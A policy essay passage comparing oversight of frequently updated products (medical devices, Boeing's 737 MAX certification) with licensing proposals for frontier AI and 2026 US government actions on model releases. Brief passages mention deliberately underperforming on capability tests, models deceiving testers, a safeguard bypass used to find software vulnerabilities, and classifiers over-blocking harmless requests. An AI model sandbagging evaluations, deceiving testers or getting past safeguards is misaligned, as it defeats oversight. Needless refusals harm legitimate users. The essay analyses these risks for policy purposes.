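Ren and colleagues also searched an American database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used different product names, but about half the recalls seem to have had no earlier outside report.

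The recall rate is an especially awkward measure for judging fast routes, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A firm that repairs a fault in its next monthly release may therefore look safer than one that files a recall for the same fault. A clean record also does not show that a device helps anyone. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the large majority of cleared devices have no linked study of patient outcomes.

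### When the manufacturer's staff approve the product

Aviation has a longer record of a regulator relying on a firm and then losing confidence in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still requires approval of each aircraft design and each finished aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees give much of that approval on its behalf. Boeing has had this authority since 2009. Employees in a special unit examine designs and issue certificates. Boeing pays them, but the rules require them to act independently of the company when they do this work.

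The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the agency approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. Its larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

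*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the test result.

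The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This failure is more troubling than cosmetic compliance because the paperwork and procedures were largely in order. The FAA missed the most dangerous change in the aircraft because the people who understood it worked for Boeing.

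Monitoring after release failed as well. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and recovered by switching off power to the system. The captain recorded the warnings but not that he had cut the power, so the next crew did not know what had worked. Boeing also discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It kept building aircraft with the broken alert and concealed the problem for over a year, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House inquiry.

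#### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the agency may also impose larger fines on manufacturers that pressure these employees. Boeing paid $1.21 million, far less than the price of one airliner, to settle two cases that alleged such pressure.

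The Act also ordered an independent review, which experts completed in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, Boeing had separated the management of the unit from its design engineers, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. But ordinary company supervisors could still influence unit members' pay and furlough ranking. Some members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing gave the panel no figures showing whether its reforms worked, and the panel concluded that the company wasn't actively checking.

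Making the unit independent within Boeing would not have been enough. The panel heard of cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

### Taking power back from Boeing

After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The inspector general later found that the FAA had followed its process for assessing risk after an accident, HSToday reported. The guidance for that process had not changed for more than a decade, according to Airlinerwatch (2023).

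In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. Such a certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and it is the last step in production. The FAA withdrew the same power for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. It returned the power in stages:

- **May 2025.** The FAA renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years, so Boeing never lost that authority as a whole.
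- **September 2025.** The FAA let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks.
- **July 2026.** The FAA gave Boeing back the power for all aircraft of both types.

The alternating weeks were a good idea because they gave the FAA a direct comparison. Over eight months it saw "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, according to FAA (2026). But the aircraft came off the same production lines in both kinds of week, so the comparison tests whether Boeing's staff inspect as strictly as the FAA's and provides little evidence of whether the aircraft had improved. It also depends on the quality of the FAA's own inspections. An earlier audit found weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve production problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth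 Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

#### Why it was slow and expensive

Before the second crash, the FAA had evidence from only one accident, and some of the most important facts were in Boeing's files. Grounding the aircraft unnecessarily would have disrupted airlines around the world. Regulators in that position tend to wait for certainty, which in this case came only when the second crash killed another 157 people.

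After the FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue certificates, FAA inspectors had to issue them at the end of the production line, which took time they could have spent watching earlier stages of assembly. When the FAA returned part of that power, it explained that this would let inspectors do more surveillance in the factory (FAA, 2025). The panel had also found that experienced staff were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA's oversight team. A regulator that delegates for years may no longer have enough people to take the work back.

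Deciding when to restore permission was also difficult. The MAX stayed grounded for more than 18 months while investigators found further problems. During that process, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A firm has more reason to influence a test when its best-selling product depends on the result.

The power that the FAA withdrew from Boeing in 2019 also had little to do with the original failure. The flaw was in the approved design, so even a perfect inspection of each finished aircraft would not have found it. Inspecting each one did, however, let the FAA confirm that Boeing had made the required repairs.

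After a panel blew out of a new MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA used a more flexible sanction, limiting production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). Boeing could keep supplying airlines, but it had to satisfy the regulator before increasing production. A software regulator could similarly limit how many new customers receive each release.

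### Whether lawsuits can replace review

If monitoring is weak and withdrawal is slow, the fear of being sued might still keep firms careful. The best-known evidence for this is *Regulating the Innovators*, by the economist Parker Rogers, which examines types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with lighter review. It compares them, before and after the change, with types that were not moved. The quantity and quality of new technology rose in the affected types, especially among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered the market, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase, and for some types the rate fell significantly.

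Rogers's explanation is that lighter review exposed firms to more lawsuits. American law protects makers of devices with full premarket approval from many state-law claims for damages, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A device that moves to the 510(k) route generally loses this protection, so its maker gains a reason to find faults before injured patients sue.

The finding suggests that a regulator can sometimes reduce review without reducing safety, but it may not apply to every product. The FDA chooses which types of device to move, and presumably chooses those whose risks it understands well after years of use. The lawsuits were not randomly assigned either, so the link between them and the fall in injuries remains an inference. The study also concerns physical devices whose failures tend to leave an identifiable victim.

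#### Harms that courts cannot trace

A patient would struggle to prove that the brain monitor's decline harmed them in particular. In the sixth month, the monitor misses seizures in 80 patients, 50 of whom it would have missed even without the decline. The chance that the decline harmed any one of them is therefore 30 in 80, or 37.5%. American civil courts generally require a patient to show that the decline more likely than not caused the harm. With only these figures, no patient could meet that standard until the eleventh month, and the decline would have caused 275 missed seizures in the first ten. A joint claim by all the patients might have a better chance, but someone would first have to discover the decline.

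Solaiman describes further obstacles for medical AI. Responsibility is spread across the manufacturer, the hospital and the physician who followed the software's advice. A manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning their physicians, who may not understand the software. The manufacturer may also refuse to disclose its algorithm on the grounds that it is intellectual property.

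#### Harms larger than the firm

A firm can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on removing the risk, although that would prevent $100 million a year in expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover the full amount and able to judge the risk. For harms that insurers won't cover, a regulator needs some review before release.

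The threat of lawsuits doesn't guarantee that a firm will take care, even when the firm can pay damages and its victims can be identified. Both were true of Boeing, but it did not redesign MCAS before the first crash. Lawsuits are probably best at replacing the part of a review that catches ordinary faults in familiar products.

### Designing the withdrawal rule

The first decision is how much to leave to the regulator's judgement. An automatic rule is more credible, because a firm can't hope that officials will hesitate. It also protects officials from lobbying. But under a badly designed rule, a firm can lose permission through bad luck. Suppose specialists check 500 seizure patients a month, and the monitor's maker loses its fast route if the monitor misses 36 or more. A monitor that still detects 95% of seizures has about a 2% chance of failing the check in any month, and about a one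 in five chance of failing at least once in a year. If the rule requires two bad months in a row, the yearly chance of a false withdrawal falls below 1%. The rule would still have a more than 90% chance of catching the gradual decline within eight months.

Automatic rules also give firms a reason to hide the figures that trigger them, so somebody other than the firm should collect those figures. The rules work only for problems that someone has foreseen, and nobody had set a threshold for a system that the FAA did not fully understand. It is probably best to make loss of the fast route automatic, since the firm can still submit each version for ordinary review, and to let officials decide whether to remove a product from use.

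The threat of partial withdrawal is more credible, because officials who can only revoke everything may do nothing until a disaster. The regulator should first take away whatever freedom the firm has misused. If the monitor's maker released a new measure without proper tests, it could lose the right to add features on its own but keep the right to ship security patches and repairs. Stopping all updates would leave patients with the faulty version, much as the EU's transition rules discouraged companies from improving old devices. Full withdrawal makes more sense when a firm has concealed evidence, because all its freedoms depend on the regulator believing its reports.

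Products already in use need a separate rule, because revoking a firm's permission does not affect the copies customers have. Under the UN's vehicle regulation, existing approvals remain valid when a manufacturer's update certificate expires. By contrast, the FAA kept the MAX out of service until Boeing had changed the design, and it required new crew procedures and training, according to FAA updates from 2020. A software firm can often act within hours by restoring an earlier version, provided that version does not have the same fault or a security hole.

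Sometimes no safe version exists, as in the sepsis test when AEGIS rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the old one. Switching off the brain monitor might then be the best choice in a hospital where specialists can read the recordings, but the worst in one that has come to depend on the monitor. The firm and its customers should therefore agree on a fallback before the first release and rehearse it. The regulator could require that rehearsal for entry to the fast route.

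## Writing a frontier AI licence that allows frequent updates

Frontier AI developers also update their products often, but a bad release can hurt people who have never used them. For example, training that makes a model better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into a hospital's network. Several companies and members of Congress have proposed licences or similar controls for frontier models. The licence should let a developer fix a flaw in its safeguards immediately, but not release a far more dangerous version without an outside check.

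### From licensing models to licensing developers

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that copies can spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of a model or even its development. Developers would also have to keep assessing a model after release as they learned more about what it could do.

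In the same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses. The framework published by Blumenthal's office would require these companies to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions cover what a company does all year, so the proposed licence was already partly a licence for the company itself.

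Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan developed that idea in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which proposed applying the rules to the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of to particular models or uses. Many earlier proposals judged a model by its training compute, the amount of computation used to train it. Training compute has become a poorer guide because a developer can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Regulating the company also covers models it uses internally and never sells.

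This approach suits frequent updates, because the company stays the same when the model changes. But it shares a weakness with the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, in which appraisers who knew a company's habits still could not tell what a particular product would do. A threshold based on company size could also miss a small firm that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

### What developers and Congress proposed in 2026

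Under OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026), the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. Khan's line-by-line analysis, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that the "mandatory" evaluation comes close to being "advisory". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead. The blueprint calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions but does not set them.

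Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. The company's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have required disclosure, with penalties for material violations. The new framework adds independent evaluators and lists several ways an agency could stop unsafe models, without choosing between them. The agency might bar a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One suggested safeguard against overreach would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger.

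Anthropic's framework also has the clearest rule for updates. A developer would publish a new system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, whenever it released a model that was materially more capable in a dangerous area than its earlier ones. It would do the same for a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The rule sensibly ignores version numbers. But "materially" is vague, the developer would be the first to judge whether a change was material, and the card is a disclosure rather than a request for permission.

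In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. A model would count as frontier if it scored highly enough on benchmarks that the body would update regularly. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. Hassabis does not say when an updated model would need another test.

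Hassabis's rivals praised the plan, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration was considering something similar under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

#### The bills in Congress

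In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a long discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto. In July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill also included a power to stop dangerous models.

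Most duties in the July bill depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has trained a model above the bill's computing threshold, earned more than $50 million in the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed private verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, but the bill itself does not oblige it to follow them.

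Under the July bill, developers do not need permission for updates. They must publish a report when they release a new model or make a "substantial modification", which means a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. Examples include adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Further training that made a model better at hacking might not fit this definition, although the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. If the verifier decides that new abilities have invalidated its earlier conclusions, it must file an extra report within seven days.

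The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also apply to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who checks | Which updates need a fresh look | Who can stop a release |
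|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The most capable models, plus yearly audits of large developers | CAISI and private auditors | Versions past thresholds that somebody has yet to set | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Large developers and their models | Private evaluators, perhaps later the government | Materially more capable models, or materially weaker safeguards | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
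| Hassabis | Models with high benchmark scores | An industry-funded standards body | Not specified | A failed test would, once tests are compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers, in tiers by size | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | New models and substantial modifications | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

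*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three newer texts on 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards, but it would also let the government block dangerous models. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

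### Paying private checkers to find problems

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble what Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called regulatory markets. In such a market, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private bodies to check that companies achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these bodies but can choose which. The bodies compete by inventing better or cheaper tests, while the government supervises them instead of examining every model. The bodies can also pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their tests more quickly. The danger is that they will also compete for developers' business by being lenient.

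In the game-theory paper *Both Eyes Open*, Paolo Bova and colleagues studied how the government should pay these checkers. They warn against paying them only for catching unsafe behaviour. Developers will learn how hard each checker looks, behave well under a careful one and cut corners under a lax one, so the careful checker will find nothing and earn nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every checker except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found.

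A hypothetical example shows why this works better. Suppose careful checking costs $2 million a year more than cursory checking, and the government pays a checker $10 million for each unsafe developer it catches. If developers always behave well under a careful checker, that checker collects no bounties and ends the year $2 million worse off than its lax rival.

Now suppose the government pays every checker $5 million but withholds the money if it discovers a problem the checker missed. The careful checker keeps $3 million after its extra costs. The lax one keeps $5 million × (1 − f) on average, where f is the government's chance of discovering what it missed. Careful checking earns more if f is above 40%. Raising the fee to $20 million lowers that threshold to 10%. A government can therefore make up for limited skill by paying more, but it still has to catch some of the missed problems.

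The July FRONTIER Act creates a similar incentive. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer did not carry out. However, the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Developers also choose their own verifiers, so they could hire the least demanding one.

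To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government do the checking itself until a private market exists. Khan considers that practical because there are only about five frontier developers. The FDA pilot struggled with nine companies, but its aim was to design a scheme that could eventually cover many more.

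### Why a device-style change plan fits badly

A change plan (PCCP) works for a medical device because the device has a fixed purpose. Fibresolve analyses chest scans, so its maker could specify which patients to test a new version on and how many it had to classify correctly. But people use the same frontier model to prepare tax returns, study proteins and write software, and a regulator can learn very little about the other tasks from a pass mark for one of them.

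A frontier model can also acquire abilities that nobody planned. When Imvaria retrained Fibresolve, the most likely bad outcome was that it would read scans less accurately, and the plan's tests would have caught that. A developer that trains a model on more code may get the improvement it wanted but also make the model better at hacking. This risk is already serious, since Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* cites Anthropic as saying that frontier systems may outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The tests in a change plan check whether a change did what the company intended, but a frontier regulator also needs to know what else it did. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even hacking ability.

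Misuse also mostly harms people other than the customer. A company that buys a coding model loses nothing when a criminal uses the same model to attack someone else, so regulation has to supply more of the incentive to make the model safe than it does for a brain monitor.

One part of the change plan, agreeing on the tests before the change, does carry over. A licence could list limits that no version may cross without review, instead of listing permitted changes.

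### One model series over a year

Suppose a developer receives a licence in January for version 1.0 of a model. With its safeguards switched off, the model solves 40% of 1,000 hacking tasks that an outside checker keeps secret. The developer must have each later version tested in the same way before release. The licence sorts changes into three tiers by comparing each version with the last one the regulator approved:

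- **The developer may act alone** if the score is no more than 5 points higher and the change adds no tools and weakens no safeguard.
- **It must give seven days' notice** if the score is more than 5 but no more than 15 points higher, if the model gets new tools, or if the developer trained it from scratch. It may go ahead unless the regulator objects.
- **It needs new permission**, which takes 30 days, if the score is more than 15 points higher, if the change weakens a safeguard, or if the developer wants to publish the weights.

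A real licence would need similar limits for biological weapons and for evading human control. With hacking alone, the year might go like this:

| Month | Change | Hacking tasks solved | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Blocks a trick that users had found for getting past the safeguards | 40% | Alone |
| March | Makes the model cheaper to run | 39% | Alone |
| May | Adds training on code | 43% | Alone |
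| June | Lets the model browse the web and run programs | 46% | Notice |
| August | Adds more training on code | 49% | Notice |
| September | Lets the model reason for much longer before answering | 57% | New permission |
| November | Introduces a separate translation model, trained from scratch | 28% | Notice |

August's version is only 3 points better at hacking than June's, but 9 points better than the one the regulator approved. The September change would have to wait until October. The regulator might then allow long reasoning only for security firms that had proved their identity, since attackers would benefit from it most.

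#### Version, compute or capability

If every new version needed permission, the developer would wait 30 days for each of the seven changes, or 210 days in total. Users could keep exploiting February's hole for a month after the developer had a fix. If only major versions needed permission, the developer could avoid review by calling September's change version 1.6.

A compute trigger would work badly for a different reason. Suppose the developer needs permission whenever it uses 50% more training compute than it used for the approved version. The September change involves no training, so it would not need permission. The translation model would need a full review if it took enough compute to train, even though it is the least capable of the year's models at hacking. Compute is still useful for deciding which developers need a licence, because a regulator can estimate it before anyone has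 tested the model.

Under the three tiers, the developer would wait 51 days in total, 30 for September's change and seven for each of the three notices. Only the most dangerous change would get a full review. But a capability trigger depends on good measurement. If the checker used only 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 45% would score between about 38% and 52% in 95% of tests. With 1,000 tasks, the range would narrow to about 42% to 48%.

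Developers would also have a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Unlike a device maker, a developer would benefit from a low score, because it brings faster release. A developer that ran its own tests could give the model too little time or leave out useful tools. An outside checker should therefore choose the tools and try hard to get the best performance out of the model. Hassabis wants the standards body to write its own secret tests, so that developers cannot train for them, and to look for signs that a model is deceiving its testers.

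#### What the developer would have to build

The developer should have to earn the first tier. The regulator could require it to restore an earlier version within an hour in a surprise drill, to show that it can detect misuse in the model's traffic, and to check models before staff use them widely inside the company. OpenAI has introduced a compulsory evaluation of this last kind for its Astra model, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A developer that failed a drill would have to seek permission for every version until it passed.

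In the small model of a firm's choice, the three tiers cut waiting from 210 days a year to 51, a saving of 159 days. If each day is worth $2 million, a developer that qualifies saves $318 million a year. Suppose the infrastructure costs $100 million a year. Investing in it pays if a careful developer is more likely to qualify than a developer with only the paperwork, by more than about 31 percentage points.

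### Objections to licensing

#### Large developers gain

A developer that gains only $200,000 for each day it releases earlier would save about $32 million from the three tiers, which is less than the cost of the same $100 million of infrastructure. Without it, the developer would have to wait 30 days to release each version, while its larger rival released immediately. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint act as a tollbooth just as a start-up reaches the frontier.

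Most of the proposals try to exempt small companies. Hassabis would leave out models that fall short of the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, which can afford an auditor. But exemptions don't help a smaller company that reaches the frontier, so the government should also pay for shared tests and charge for reviews in proportion to revenue. This would reduce large companies' advantage without lowering the standard.

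#### Open-weight developers cannot qualify

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot withdraw a faulty version or see how people use the model, so it would fail the drills for the first tier, however careful it was.

Lehane replies that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, so frontier rules need not affect them. That reply doesn't cover an open model that does reach the frontier. For such a model, the regulator could treat publishing the weights as a separate decision and judge the model by what it can do after someone removes its safeguards. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, while it could still be fixed or withdrawn, and publish the weights if no serious problem appeared.

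That is stricter than the treatment of closed models, but publishing weights is irreversible. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cover modified copies of a model but could not retrieve them from people's computers. Foreign models pose a harder problem. Castro argues that American developers would bear the cost of approval while people downloaded similar models from abroad. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from every country. That might keep foreign models out of American products, but it would not stop a determined criminal from using them.

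#### Regulators lack the skill

Most of the experts who could judge these models work for the companies that make them. Khan estimates CAISI's likely budget at about $100 million a year and thinks that hiring these experts at competitive salaries would strain it more than the cost of computing would. Many of them would come from the developers and might later return, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest.

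The choice of trigger affects how many experts the regulator needs. If five developers each had a year like the one above, a rule that covered every version would require 35 full reviews. The three tiers would require five, along with 15 notices. A team that took 30 days over each review could complete all five in five months. This only partly answers the objection, because the regulator would still need people who could tell a good hacking test from a bad one, though far fewer of them.

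#### Approval slows down defenders

Security teams use the same models as attackers, so a delay can leave known flaws unfixed for longer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a limited "defenders window" in which frontier AI can help protect important systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. Castro fears delays much longer than 30 days and notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He also expects approval to become political, with officials delaying the products of companies they dislike.

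A regulator can reduce the delay by letting vetted security teams use a model while the review continues. The developer in the example could have given September's version to hospitals' security staff a month before everyone else. This gives defenders a head start. But the regulator has to keep the list open to small organisations, or only the best-connected will be protected.

The law needs to limit the political risk. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to give written reasons for a final order and defend it in court. The bill would also bar other officials, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model on the same grounds. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to ask a court to impose a remedy. These limits seem better than letting officials ask a company to hold back a model without following any published rule.

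### Which proposals would pay for safety infrastructure

A licence can give careful developers a time advantage only if careless developers have to wait longer. OpenAI's blueprint would make both wait for the same evaluation and then let both release their models. A careful developer might win some customers when the results came out, but it would gain no time. The July FRONTIER Act would impose no wait. It would require developers to pay for audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and so might raise the minimum standard without rewarding anyone for exceeding it.

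Anthropic's framework could give careful developers a real advantage if a government chose one of its stronger options. A developer with an inadequate evaluation might be unable to release its next model for months, while a careful rival kept releasing models. Assigning evaluators at random would make it harder to qualify on paperwork alone. But a government could adopt the framework with fines as the only penalty, and a company with billions in revenue might treat those as a routine expense.

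Under Hassabis's plan, compulsory tests would reward a developer whose safeguards passed the first time, since a rival that failed would have to fix its model and try again. But every developer would face the same review of up to 30 days, even one with far better monitoring and rollback. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would make developers wait longer, so faster approval could be a bigger reward, but only if the regulator let careful developers earn it for later versions.

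The SAFE AI Act could make it hardest for developers to bluff, because government evaluators working inside a company would see whether its engineers rehearsed a rollback. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, so a developer could not turn all its extra safety into extra speed. However, Hashim and colleagues report that most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, a developer that made seven changes a year would have released about ten more changes.

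## Judging the controls on frontier AI releases now in force

While Congress debated licences in 2026, the US government was already using an executive order, informal requests and, in one case, export controls to influence when developers released their most capable models. These episodes are the first real evidence of how government review affects frontier AI releases, though there are very few of them.

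### The June order

The Commerce Department agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In it, he told security agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may help choose those partners.

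The 30 days end before any trusted partner gets the model, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly. Reviewers might also run out of time to find the risks. The order does not specify whether a developer should submit an updated version of a model the government has already seen.

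### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

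Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

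The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable was available again the next day, after 19 days offline.

The new classifier was probably a condition for lifting the controls, though the public evidence is incomplete. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that US officials had told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it addressed their security concerns. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). He reserved the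 right to reimpose a licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. The published passages of the letter don't mention the classifier, but a source at Anthropic told Reuters that it targeted the technique behind the government's concern.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. It would then block about 1,000 harmless requests for each attack it stops. These blocks inconvenience customers, but the government decides whether the model can return, so a developer under pressure has reason to block too much. A regulator should therefore measure harmless requests blocked as well as attacks stopped.

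Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. An agreed scale could help officials decide which faults justify withdrawing a model, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

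### A limited release for GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

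OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

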